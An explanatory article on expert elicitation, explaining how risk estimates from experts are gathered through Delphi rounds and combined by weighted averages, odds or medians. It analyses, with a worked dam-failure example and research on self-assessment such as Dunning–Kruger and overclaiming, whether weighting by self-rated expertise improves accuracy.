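# Weighting expert risk estimates by self-rated expertise

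## How experts' risk estimates are collected and combined

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from experts where data are scarce. Engineers, ecologists and health agencies use it to quantify harms that have rarely or never happened, such as the failure of a large dam or the spread of a new virus. Organisers often also ask the experts how much they know about each question. They can then use these self-ratings to decide whose estimates to include and how much weight to give them.

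Analysts can estimate the risk of a common harm by counting cases, but a rare harm leaves too few cases for this and an unprecedented one leaves none. For example, a hundred years without a failure is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a yearly chance of up to about 3%, and a 3% yearly chance would make a failure within fifty years more likely than not. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, note that statistical models typically beat human intuition when data are plentiful and structured, but that people can draw on similar cases when data are sparse. One of the 53 articles in their review asked experts how rainfall would change over the next million years.

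Combined expert estimates are still opinion. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend that analysts turn to experts only when other data are insufficient and more are unlikely to become available.

### Defining the event, choosing the experts, asking

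Organisers start by defining the event, and small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% still did when the question stated that this would let radicals hold meetings. A word like "catastrophe" is also a problem because each expert may interpret it differently. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of harm from AI over five years. They defined the highest level of severity with examples such as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. After a pilot test, they had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

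Suppose five engineers have to estimate the chance that a dam fails within the next fifty years, where "fails" means an uncontrolled release of water that floods the town below.

Hanea and colleagues report that credentials and peer recommendations do not correlate with the quality of people's judgements about uncertain facts, so they advise organisers to look for variety in knowledge and background. They also cite simulations and experiments that support using groups of 5 to 12 people. In a smaller group one outlier can swing the average, and beyond 12 each additional person adds very little. Rowe and Wright allow up to 20, and both ranges are rules of thumb.

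Each engineer then answers in private, before hearing anyone else. When the event belongs to a larger class, Rowe and Wright prefer asking for a frequency rather than a probability, such as how many of a hundred dams like this one would fail in fifty years. They cite a study in which 80% of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better, although the survival rate for new businesses can be as low as 33%. Asking about the class pushes people to think about that survival rate. Hanea and colleagues also suggest asking for a lower and an upper bound, to make experts consider how they might be wrong, though they admit that few studies have tested whether it does. Experts can also be asked for the chance that the dam holds, as a simple check, because the two figures should add up to 100%. Most people's answers do with two outcomes, but with a longer list of mutually exclusive outcomes,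 more people give probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

The five engineers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. They rate their own expertise, in the same order, as 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 on a scale from 1 (little knowledge) to 5 (expert).

### Feedback and the Delphi procedure

Organisers can combine the experts' first answers, but many prefer to show each expert what the others said and ask again. The best-known way to do this is the Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds that the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, developed in the 1950s.

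*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) gives a reason for each feature of the method. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals. In an ordinary meeting, the person who talks the most tends to sway the group, though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Organisers control the feedback by passing on a summary of each round, which cuts out irrelevant discussion. At the end they take a statistic, usually the median, as the group's answer, so participants don't have to agree and their answers may still vary widely.

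For the five engineers, the summary of round one would show a median of 5% and quartiles of 2% and 10%. In the classical version, the organisers would ask the two engineers outside the quartiles, at 1% and 30%, to explain their estimates. The engineer at 30% may have seen an inspection report about seepage under the foundations, or she may have counted minor overflows as failures, which would reveal a fault in the question. The organisers then circulate the reasons without names, everyone may revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Rowe and Wright think three structured rounds are generally enough, partly because panellists drop out as the rounds go on. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds and showed their panel histograms of the ratings together with the written reasons. Of their 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

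The evidence favours Delphi, with some qualifications. Rowe and Wright count 12 studies in which Delphi panels beat a plain average of independent answers and two in which they did worse. Delphi also beat ordinary meetings by five studies to one. But seven of the 12 studies give only qualified support, and much of the research used students and trivia questions. In Dalkey's comparison, ten graduate students answered twenty almanac questions, some by questionnaire and some in structured discussion. The questionnaire answers were closer to the truth on 13 of the 20 questions, which is not statistically significant by itself.

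It is less clear what the feedback should contain. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, panellists who saw other people's reasons changed their minds less often than those who saw only averages, but their estimates improved more when they did. Dalkey had found no gain from circulating reasons.

Convergence doesn't prove much on its own either. In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) reported that the median usually moved towards the truth on questions with a checkable answer. For long-range forecasts, he claimed only that opinions converged, and he could not tell how much of that came from new information, second thoughts or social pressure. The same limits apply when experts estimate the risk of an unprecedented harm.

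In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, experts answer once and see no feedback. Under the IDEA protocol, they discuss their first answers and then give new ones in private. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the group settles on a single distribution. Hanea and colleagues know of no well-powered experiment that compares the three.

### Forms and uses of self-rating

A self-rating can cover a whole field, a single question, or an expert's standing among colleagues. Rating a field takes the least effort, and Saeri and colleagues did this by having panellists identify which of the 24 risk areas they knew. But it is also the coarsest method, because a specialist in foundations and a specialist in flood forecasting could both rate themselves highly on "dam safety" when only the first would know much about seepage. In several of the experiments that Dalkey and his team ran at RAND in 1968,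 people instead rated their answer to each question, generally from 1 to 5.

RAND had by then tried two more forms of self-rating. In one, experts estimated their confidence relative to a reference group. This is meant to correct for people using the scale differently, as when one person's 4 means the same as another's 2, but it takes some guesswork in an anonymous panel because nobody knows who the others are. In the other, experts ranked the questions from the one they felt most competent to answer to the least. Such a ranking cannot be used to tell which of two people knows more.

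Competence also differs from confidence. An engineer may feel unsure about a particular dam precisely because she knows dams thoroughly. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, an exercise on two flame retardants, the experts complained that the questionnaire let them mark "very low confidence" but had no box for "out of my expertise" or "I don't know". They thought the distinction very important. If organisers treat the two replies as the same, they discard the estimates of well-informed experts who are unsure along with those of people who are guessing.

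Organisers have put self-ratings to three main uses:

- As a weight. Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964), in *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, computed a Delphi panel's consensus from the members' ratings of their own competence.
- As an expertise filter, which counts an expert's answers only on subjects where the expert claims knowledge. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues the filter left between 34 and 163 raters per risk.
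- To choose a subgroup. Everybody answers every question, and the organisers then report the answers of those with high ratings. RAND's *The Delphi Method, III* examined whether such subgroups are in fact more accurate.

Rowe and Wright point out that choosing a subgroup gives some people a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. A filter does the same. When everyone has answered, the organisers can compare the subgroup with the full panel to see how the selection changed the result. They cannot do this when a filter excludes people before the question is asked, because they have no answers from those people. Saeri and colleagues raise a related worry about their own survey, that experts may be particularly concerned about the areas they specialise in.

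Dalkey also averaged a panel's self-ratings on each question to indicate how far to trust the group's answer, without changing the answer itself. In their review, Rowe and Wright are wary of using self-ratings to combine the final estimates and recommend equal weights. Hanea and colleagues are also wary in theirs, and would accept unequal weights only if these come from past performance on similar tasks.

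### Combining the answers

The most common rule is the weighted average of probabilities. If expert *i* gives probability *p*ᵢ and has weight *w*ᵢ, the combined estimate is

$$P = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

McAndrew and colleagues trace this "opinion pool" to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961. With equal weights it is the plain average that Francis Galton used in 1907. The five engineers' answers add up to 48 percentage points, so equal weighting gives 48/5 = 9.6%. For self-weighting, each answer counts as many times as its owner's self-rating:

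$$\frac{1(1)+2(2)+2(5)+3(10)+5(30)}{1+2+2+3+5} = \frac{195}{13} = 15\%$$

A different rule averages odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. The weighted geometric mean of the odds, turned back into a probability, is

$$O = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i/\sum_j w_j}, \qquad P = \frac{O}{1+O}$$

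The unweighted geometric mean of the engineers' odds is about 0.055, or a probability of 5.2%. Weighting by the self-ratings raises the odds to about 0.107 and the probability to 9.6%.

The median is the middle estimate when the estimates are sorted from lowest to highest. The weighted median is the estimate at which the running total of the weights, added in that order, passes half of their sum.

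| Rule | Equal weights | Self-weighted | Only self-ratings of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 9.6% | 15% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.2% | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| Median | 5% | 10% | 20% |

Every cell uses the same five answers, yet the results range from 5% to 20%. If the answers were simply averaged and the other four stayed the same, the most worried engineer's answer would have to rise from 30% to 82% to bring the average up to 20%, or fall to 7% to bring it down to 5%. Anyone who reports "the experts' estimate" for this dam has chosen a way to combine the answers, and that choice can change the estimate by this much, whether or not they mention it.

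The rules give different results because each is sensitive to different answers. In the plain average, one engineer's answer accounts for 30 of the 48 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds responds strongly to very low answers because it works on ratios. If the engineer with the lowest estimate had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the plain average would have fallen from 9.6% to 9.4%, but the geometric mean of odds would have fallen from 5.2% to 2.1%. A single answer of 0% would have reduced it to zero. The median would not have changed in either case.

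The self-ratings raise the estimate here only because the engineers who claim the most knowledge also give the highest figures. If the same ratings were assigned in the opposite order, the self-weighted average would fall to 5.5%. The result also depends on how ratings are converted to weights. Counting a person with a rating of 5 exactly five times as much as a person with a rating of 1 is arbitrary. Squaring the ratings first would be just as defensible and would give an average of about 20%. Using a cut-off is equally arbitrary. Requiring a self-rating of at least 2 gives 11.8%, while requiring at least 4 gives 30%, which is one person's estimate.

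### Scoring the answers: calibration and the Brier score

McAndrew and colleagues find no accepted theory of how to combine experts' opinions, so researchers compare rules for combining them by their results. Two measures are common in these comparisons.

Forecasts are calibrated when events given a probability of, say, 20% happen about 20% of the time. If an engineer gives each of fifty dams a 20% chance of failing and ten fail, she is calibrated at that level. Calibration is not enough by itself, since someone who knows only that a fifth of such dams fail could give every dam 20% and be calibrated without being able to tell a sound dam from a weak one. Averaging can also spoil calibration, because a weighted average of experts' calibrated predictive distributions is too spread out, a result that McAndrew and colleagues take from Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting.

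The Brier score measures error. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *x*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over *N* questions:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - x_t)^2$$

An estimate can be scored by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the dam fails and 0 if it holds. Lower scores are better. If the dam fails, an engineer who said 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and one who said 1% scores 0.98. If it holds, they score 0.09 and 0.0001.

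One dam is therefore little evidence of which engineer forecasts better, because either can get the better score by luck. Rare events make this worse. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is one in a thousand has overstated the risk tenfold, but the error adds only about 0.00008 to the average penalty. Detecting a difference that small would take a very large number of questions. For the harms that most need elicitation, there may not be even one question with a known answer. Only 22 of the 53 articles that McAndrew and colleagues reviewed scored their forecasts with a formal measure, and most articles did not evaluate their methods because no true answer existed to compare them with.

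## What weighting can gain or lose in theory

We can calculate how much unequal weights could improve or worsen an estimate, even without outcomes to score it against. The result depends mostly on how often the extra weight goes to the more accurate experts.

### Independent errors

Suppose each expert's estimate is the true value plus an error. Suppose also that the errors are unbiased, meaning they average zero over many questions, and independent, meaning one expert's error does not help predict another's. The variance of expert i's errors, written σᵢ², is the average of their squares, so a less accurate expert has a larger variance.

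If the weights add up to 1, the error of the pooled estimate is the weighted sum of the individual errors. Squaring that sum produces one term for each expert and a cross term for each pair. The cross terms average zero because the errors are independent, which leaves

$$E = \sum_i w_i^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

When the estimates are probabilities, reducing *E* lowers the expected Brier score by the same amount. The rest of the score comes from chance in the outcome.

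To find the best weights, consider moving a sliver of weight from one expert to another. The move raises *E* in proportion to *w*σ² for the expert who gains weight and lowers it in proportion to *w*σ² for the one who loses it. At the best weights no such move can help, so *w*σ² must be the same for everybody. Each weight is then proportional to one over that expert's variance:

$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}, \qquad E_{\min} = \frac{1}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

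*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of this research, traces the approach to a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger on combining pairs of forecasts.

Suppose four experts' errors have variances of 1, 1, 4 and 4, so the typical error of the last two is twice that of the first two. With equal weights, the variance of the pooled error is (1 + 1 + 4 + 4)/16 = 0.625. The best weights, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, reduce it by 36%, to 0.40. But if the organisers mistake the less accurate pair for the more accurate one and use weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, the variance rises to 1.30, more than twice what it would be with equal weights.

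Favouring the less accurate group adds 0.675 to the error, three times the 0.225 removed by favouring the more accurate group. This ratio holds for any two equally large groups of experts, however much they differ in accuracy, as long as the organisers use the weights that would be best if they knew which experts were more accurate. To do no worse than equal weighting, the organisers need at least three quarters of the experts they favour to be the more accurate ones. If self-ratings were unrelated to accuracy, only half would be, and the expected error would be 0.85. Weighting by uninformative ratings is therefore worse than weighting everyone equally, at least with weights this unequal.

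Gentler weights need less from the ratings, and a filter needs more:

| Weight of each favoured expert | Weight of each other expert | Error if the accurate pair is favoured | Error if the other pair is favoured | Share of favoured experts who must be accurate to match equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 58% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 75% |
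| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 92% |

The last row shows an expertise filter that keeps two of the four experts. Even when it keeps the more accurate two, the result is worse than with weights of 0.4 and 0.1, because the filter discards the useful information in the other two estimates.

So self-ratings need to be only somewhat better than chance to justify a slight tilt, but very good to justify a filter. The gain from a cautious tilt is small. If three quarters of the favoured experts are the accurate ones, the best weights are about 0.325 for each favoured expert and 0.175 for each of the others. These reduce the error to 0.57, which is 9% below equal weighting.

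### Shared bias and correlated errors

So far the experts' errors have had nothing in common, which is rarely true of people who trained together and read the same reports. Suppose all four engineers on a dam rely on an inspection method that misses a certain kind of crack, so that all their estimates are off by the same amount *b*. Since the weights add up to 1, the pooled estimate is off by *b* too, whatever the weights are:

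$$E = b^2 + \sum_i w_i^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

With *b* = 1, the errors in the example become 1.625 for equal weights, 1.40 for the best weights and 2.30 for the wrong ones. The best weights still reduce the error by 0.225, but this is now 14% of the equal-weight error instead of 36%. A larger panel does not reduce the *b*² term either.

Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, analyze the general case, in which people's biases differ and their errors may be correlated. They find that a weighted crowd nearly always beats picking its single best member, even when the members are biased, because averaging reduces random error enough to compensate. The crowd's estimate can still be far from the truth.

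Organisers can remove a bias if they have a record of it. Ban and Mansour (2018), in *Are All Experts Equally Good?*, studied stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings from 2010 to 2016, judging each analyst on at least six years of earlier forecasts. Weighting the analysts by their expected accuracy improved on the plain average by only 3% for S&P 500 companies and 5% for NASDAQ-100 companies. Subtracting each analyst's usual error for the company improved on it by 15% and 22%. An earlier study had claimed a 29% improvement from similar weighting, but Ban and Mansour could not get close to that with newer data. Their bias correction, however, needs a long series of outcomes, which nobody has for a disaster that has never happened, and a self-rating does not show which way an expert tends to err.

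Errors can also be correlated without being identical. If *n* experts have the same variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of the plain average is

$$E = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the first as a constant that adding experts cannot reduce. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express the same problem by equating a set of dependent sources with a smaller number of independent ones. For equally accurate experts, this number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026), a preprint on groups that decide by vote, uses the formula to show that a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones. At a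 correlation of 0.3, twelve experts are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones and a hundred to 3.3, which fits the rule of thumb that a panel gains little beyond a dozen members.

The best weights also depend on how correlated the experts' errors are. Suppose two engineers learned from the same teacher, and their errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A third engineer's errors have a variance of 2 and are uncorrelated with theirs. The best weights are about 0.34 for each of the first two and 0.32 for the third. The third gets nearly the same weight despite being much less accurate, because each of the first two adds little to the other. Davis-Stober and colleagues likewise find that the most useful person to add to a crowd may be less skilled than the alternatives, provided that the person's errors are negatively correlated with everyone else's. Self-ratings cannot identify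 such a person, because experts rate how much they know, not how much their knowledge overlaps with the panel's.

The effect of correlated errors on the gain from weighting depends on how much of the shared error each expert has. If all experts have the same amount, the gain shrinks in proportion, just as it does with a shared bias. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, proves that with enough forecasters the best weights and equal weights then both leave only the shared error, provided that the remaining errors have no common factor. But if the less accurate experts have more of the shared error, weighting can gain more than it would with independent errors. If every pair of the four experts in the example has a correlation of 0.5, equal weights produce an error of 1.44, while averaging only the accurate two gives 0.75. A filter that kept those two would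 therefore help a lot, but one that kept the other two would raise the error to 3.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have tested weighting on forecasts with known outcomes. As Wang and colleagues recount, the plain average often does better than elaborate weighting schemes, even though economists can estimate each forecaster's variance from past errors and should therefore be able to come close to the best weights. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004.

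The usual explanation is that the weights are themselves estimates. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the cost for two forecasts, *y*₁ and *y*₂, when the organisers use an estimated weight *ŵ*:

$$\text{added error} = \mathrm{var}(\hat{w})\;\mathrm{var}(y_1 - y_2)$$

If two independent forecasters have error variances of 1 and 4, equal weights give a combined error variance of 1.25, and the best weights, 0.8 and 0.2, reduce it to 0.80. If the estimate of the first weight is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.3, it adds 0.09 × 5 = 0.45, where 5 is the variance of the difference between the forecasts. This cancels the gain from weighting. With variances of 1 and 2, a standard deviation of about 0.17 is enough to cancel it.

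Short records make such imprecision likely. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) point out in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* that estimating all the variances and correlations is often infeasible when the record is short relative to the number of experts, and that the weights can be unstable even if one ignores the correlations. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes earlier work in which the estimated weights were often further from the true best weights than equal weights were.

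This explains the puzzle only if the possible gain is also modest, and Elliott's data suggest that it usually is. He took forecasts of American economic growth since 1980 from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and formed 9,015 groups of three people who had all forecast at least 15 of the same quarters. For each group, he estimated the best weights on the first two thirds of the record and tested them on the rest. The plain average did better than these weights in 64% of the groups. The forecasters' error variances were similar, perhaps because poor forecasters drop out. Their errors were also strongly correlated, and only one of 1,229 pairs had a negative correlation.

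Elliott also calculated that if the variances are equal and neither the correlations nor the weights are negative, the plain average's error is at most 11% above the minimum for three forecasts and 25% for four. These limits do not apply to the experts with variances of 1 and 4, for whom the plain average's error was 56% above the minimum. In his simulations with four forecasts and 40 past observations, estimated weights did about 7% worse than the plain average when equal weights were best, but the plain average did 12% worse than estimated weights when the best weights were far from equal.

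*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) attributes the puzzle to noise in the underlying forecasts, which come from statistical models, rather than to imprecise weights. When two combinations use the same models, this noise can hide even large differences due to the weights, so a test may fail to detect a real improvement.

Equal weights do not always give the best results, either. Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, tested a range of weighting schemes on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. Few beat the plain average for growth and unemployment. More did for inflation, but after allowing for the number of schemes tested, they cautioned against assuming that the improvement would last. In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 data series, the runner-up was a method that learned to weight nine statistical models according to the features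 of each series. Su and colleagues pulled the weights towards a set based on past performance and gave less weight to forecasts far from the group's centre. Their method outperformed those they compared it with on Walmart sales and economic indicators. They note that an outlying forecaster may have private information, which is a serious concern when only one engineer has seen the seepage report.

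Self-ratings have an advantage over these estimated weights because organisers can collect them without a record of past errors. But noise in self-ratings harms the pooled estimate just as noise in estimated weights does, and nobody can measure that noise without outcomes. Weighting gained little on average in these studies even though the experts had track records, which is a reason to keep any weights based on self-ratings close to equal.

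### When belief and claimed expertise go together

The calculations above treat the weights as fixed in advance and unrelated to the experts' answers. Self-ratings can break this assumption. People who think a danger is serious have a reason to spend years studying it, while those who think it negligible will probably work on something else. Weighting by self-rated expertise will then favor the estimates of people who think the danger is serious.

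Suppose half of a field of 100 people put the chance of a disaster at 2% and the other half put it at 20%. The average for the whole field is 11%. Now suppose that 80% of the worried half claim expertise, but only 20% of the unworried half do. The filter keeps 40 people who say 20% and 10 who say 2%, so the filtered average is

$$\frac{40(20\%) + 10(2\%)}{50} = 16.4\%$$

The filter has only changed the mix of people, from an even split to four worried respondents for every unworried one. Nobody has changed their mind or answered dishonestly. A survey of 10,000 people with the same habits would also give 16.4%, so a larger sample would make the figure look more precise without changing it. If the unworried half tended to claim expertise instead, the filtered average would be 5.6%.

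Self-weighting reduces the shift but does not remove it. If people who claim expertise count five times as much as those who don't, the average is 14.6%. Filtering moves the median further, since most of the people who remain say 20%.

The filtered figure may still be the better one, because studying a risk can give people good reason to worry about it. Suppose all 100 people began at 2%, and 50 of them then read the dam's inspection records and sensibly moved to 20%. If people claimed expertise in the same proportions as before, the survey would again give 11% for the field and 16.4% for the self-declared experts. The filtered figure would then be closer to the informed view of 20%, and if anything too low, because it still includes ten people who have not read the records. The same dispute may arise over surveys of AI risk.

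The gap of 5.4 percentage points is therefore compatible with either explanation, and other evidence is needed to choose between them. Organisers could ask people for an estimate before they enter the field and again some years later, to see whether the concern came first. They would also have to follow people who leave, since those reassured by their studies may move to other work. A quicker test would be to give the inspection records to a random sample of the unworried half. If their estimates moved most of the way to 20%, the records would account for much of the gap, and if they stayed near 2%, the case for selection would be stronger.

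## How well people judge their own knowledge

Self-ratings can improve an estimate only if the people who rate themselves highly tend to know more. Psychologists check this by asking people how good they are at something, testing them on it, and correlating the ratings with the scores. A correlation of 1 means ratings and scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

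### The correlation between self-ratings and performance

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, averaged the results of 22 meta-analyses covering more than 330,000 people (Iowa State University, 2014). The average correlation between self-rated ability and measured performance was 0.29. The correlation was positive in all 22 meta-analyses and ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills to 0.63 for language competence. It was 0.22 for medical skills and 0.27 for knowledge of a subject, which is the closest of these abilities to what a risk panel rates.

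To see what 0.29 means for a panel of ten, suppose that self-ratings and ability both follow a bell curve. If we pick two members at random, the chance that the one with the higher self-rating is also the more able is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

which is 59% when *r* is 0.29. If the organisers pick the five members with the highest self-ratings, on average 2.9 of the five will belong to the more able half, compared with 2.5 if they had drawn lots. The member with the highest self-rating is the most able of the ten about 20% of the time, compared with 10% by luck.

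This is barely enough to justify unequal weights. In the earlier example, where half the experts had four times the error variance of the other half, even the gentlest weights in the table helped only if at least 58% of the favoured experts were from the more accurate half, and the filter helped only if at least 92% were. If 59% are, the best weights for a panel of ten are about 0.11 for each favoured expert and 0.09 for each of the others, which reduces the error by about 1%.

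The correlation on a real panel could be higher or lower than 0.29. Tests measure ability imperfectly, and correcting for this raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35 in the ten meta-analyses that reported both figures. But many of these studies used students or other groups with a wide range of ability, while the members of an expert panel have all passed some kind of selection. If panel members differ only half as much in ability and their self-ratings are just as noisy, a correlation of 0.29 falls to 0.15.

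Zell and Krizan point out that a correlation also does not show whether people rate themselves too high or too low overall. If everyone on a five-point scale rates themselves one point too high, the correlation stays the same, but self-weighting becomes more equal. Ratings of 1 and 3 become 2 and 4, so the second person gets twice the weight of the first instead of three times. A cut-off at 3 would also let in people the organisers meant to exclude.

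### The Dunning–Kruger effect

The best-known claim about self-assessment is that the least able people overrate themselves the most. It comes from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), which reports four studies of Cornell University students. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored them against the ratings of professional comedians. The students then rated their own ability to recognise what is funny as a percentile, with 50 as average. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 58th.

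The other three studies used tests with definite right answers. The estimates below are for general ability in the subject:

| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual percentile | Bottom quarter: own estimate | Top quarter: actual percentile | Top quarter: own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12th | 68th | 86th | 74th |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 67th | 89th | 72nd |
| Logic puzzles with cards | 140 | 13th | 55th | 90th | 76th |

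Kruger and Dunning argue that people often need the same skills to do a task well as to notice that they have done it badly. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and fail to see the mistake.

Critics reply that much the same pattern would appear if everybody judged themselves equally badly. Whenever two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one will on average be less extreme on the other, an effect called regression to the mean. The lowest and highest scorers on the test will therefore both give estimates nearer the average. If most people also rate themselves above average, all the estimates move up, which increases the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top.

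In the joke study, the students' average estimate was the 66th percentile, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.39 with their scores. The published statistics imply that students who scored 10 percentile points higher gave estimates only about 2.5 points higher on average. For a student at the 12th percentile, 38 points below the middle, a straight line with that slope predicts an estimate of about 66 − 9 = 57. The bottom quarter's actual average was 58. For a student at the 88th percentile, the line predicts 75, which is 13 points too low, whereas the prediction for the student at the 12th percentile is 45 points too high. The line has to fit these students on average because it comes from their own data, but it did not have to fit the bottom quarter this well. The result can therefore be explained without assuming that the least able students are especially blind to their own ability.

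Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection. They argued that regression alone would make the errors at the top and bottom equally large, but this does not answer the version of the objection that includes a general tendency to overrate oneself. Their training experiment is better evidence. After the card puzzles, they taught half of the students the underlying logic for about ten minutes, then asked everyone to review their own answers. The 19 trained students from the bottom quarter lowered their estimate of how many of the ten puzzles they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0. The 18 untrained students from that quarter raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Regression cannot explain why training would make this difference. But the puzzles are known for having a wrong answer that looks right, and instruction that exposes the trick will help people find their mistakes. People may find it easier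 to notice their own ignorance on other tasks.

Later work has left the matter partly open. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test scores. The relationship was close to a straight line, and low scorers' estimates were no more erratic than anyone else's, so they concluded that the effect is mostly a statistical artefact. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic studies with thousands of participants and fitted models that allowed for regression. They still found that low performers were worse at telling whether they had answered correctly. *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), a follow-up that Kruger and Dunning co-wrote, also defends the original explanation. *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), a Nautilus interview with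 Dunning, calls the effect "often-cited and still-debated".

Both sides accept that poor performers place themselves far too high. But the bottom quarter still rated themselves below the top quarter in every row of the table, which matters more for weighting. In the logical reasoning study, however, the two groups differed by 74 percentile points in actual performance and by only 6 in their self-ratings. Weights based on such ratings would be nearly equal, with slightly more weight going to the better performers.

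Weighting by self-rated expertise can also favor people who know less. Dolan (2022), in *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest*, describes research in *Science Advances* in which the people most opposed to the scientific consensus tended to score lowest on science knowledge and rate their own knowledge highest. The participants were not expert panels, but the result shows that the correlation between self-rated and actual knowledge, though positive on average, can reverse on a contested subject, where self-ratings may reflect how strongly people hold their views.

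### Overclaiming

If self-ratings are this loosely tied to knowledge, people must be basing them partly on something else. To find out what, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people about things that do not exist. Claiming to know such things is called overclaiming. Measuring it has an advantage over an ordinary test because the claim is indisputably wrong.

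In one study, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, such as "pre-rated stocks", were made up. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the made-up terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The researchers found the same pattern in biology, literature, philosophy and geography. In another study, they warned 49 participants that some terms would be fake, but self-declared experts still claimed to know more about the fake terms than the others did.

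An experiment on geography indicates that feeling expert can cause people to claim knowledge they don't have. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, the researchers randomly assigned people to take an easy quiz about famous American places, a hard quiz about obscure ones, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz thought they knew more about geography, and they were then more likely to claim knowledge of places that do not exist. Organisers who warm up a panel with easy practice questions could likewise raise their experts' self-ratings without making them more knowledgeable.

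Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, combined 17 of their own studies and also compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. People with more real knowledge overclaimed less, particularly if they also saw themselves as experts, though the paper describes this protection as modest. A high self-rating can therefore come from someone who knows the subject or from someone who only feels familiar with it, and the rating alone is not enough to tell them apart.

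How much knowledge people claim seems to depend on the other items in the questionnaire. In seven studies summarised by OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of a management journal, people claimed more knowledge of invented concepts when these appeared among familiar terms than among obscure ones. Someone who has just recognised "bond" and "annuity" infers that they know about finance and will probably know the next term too. For the same reason, an expert might claim more knowledge of an obscure hazard when it follows several well-known ones in a risk survey. Organisers could check for this by randomising the order of the hazards, or by adding an invented one to see who claims to know it. The invented hazard would catch some overclaiming, but experts who don't claim to know it may still be poor at estimating the real risks.

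### Confidence in one answer and expertise in a field

Experts who rightly claim expertise in a field can still misjudge which of their answers to trust. For *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) quizzed experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and asked how confident they were in each answer. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game*, the experts were less overconfident on average, but only because they got more answers right. When the experts were wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts.

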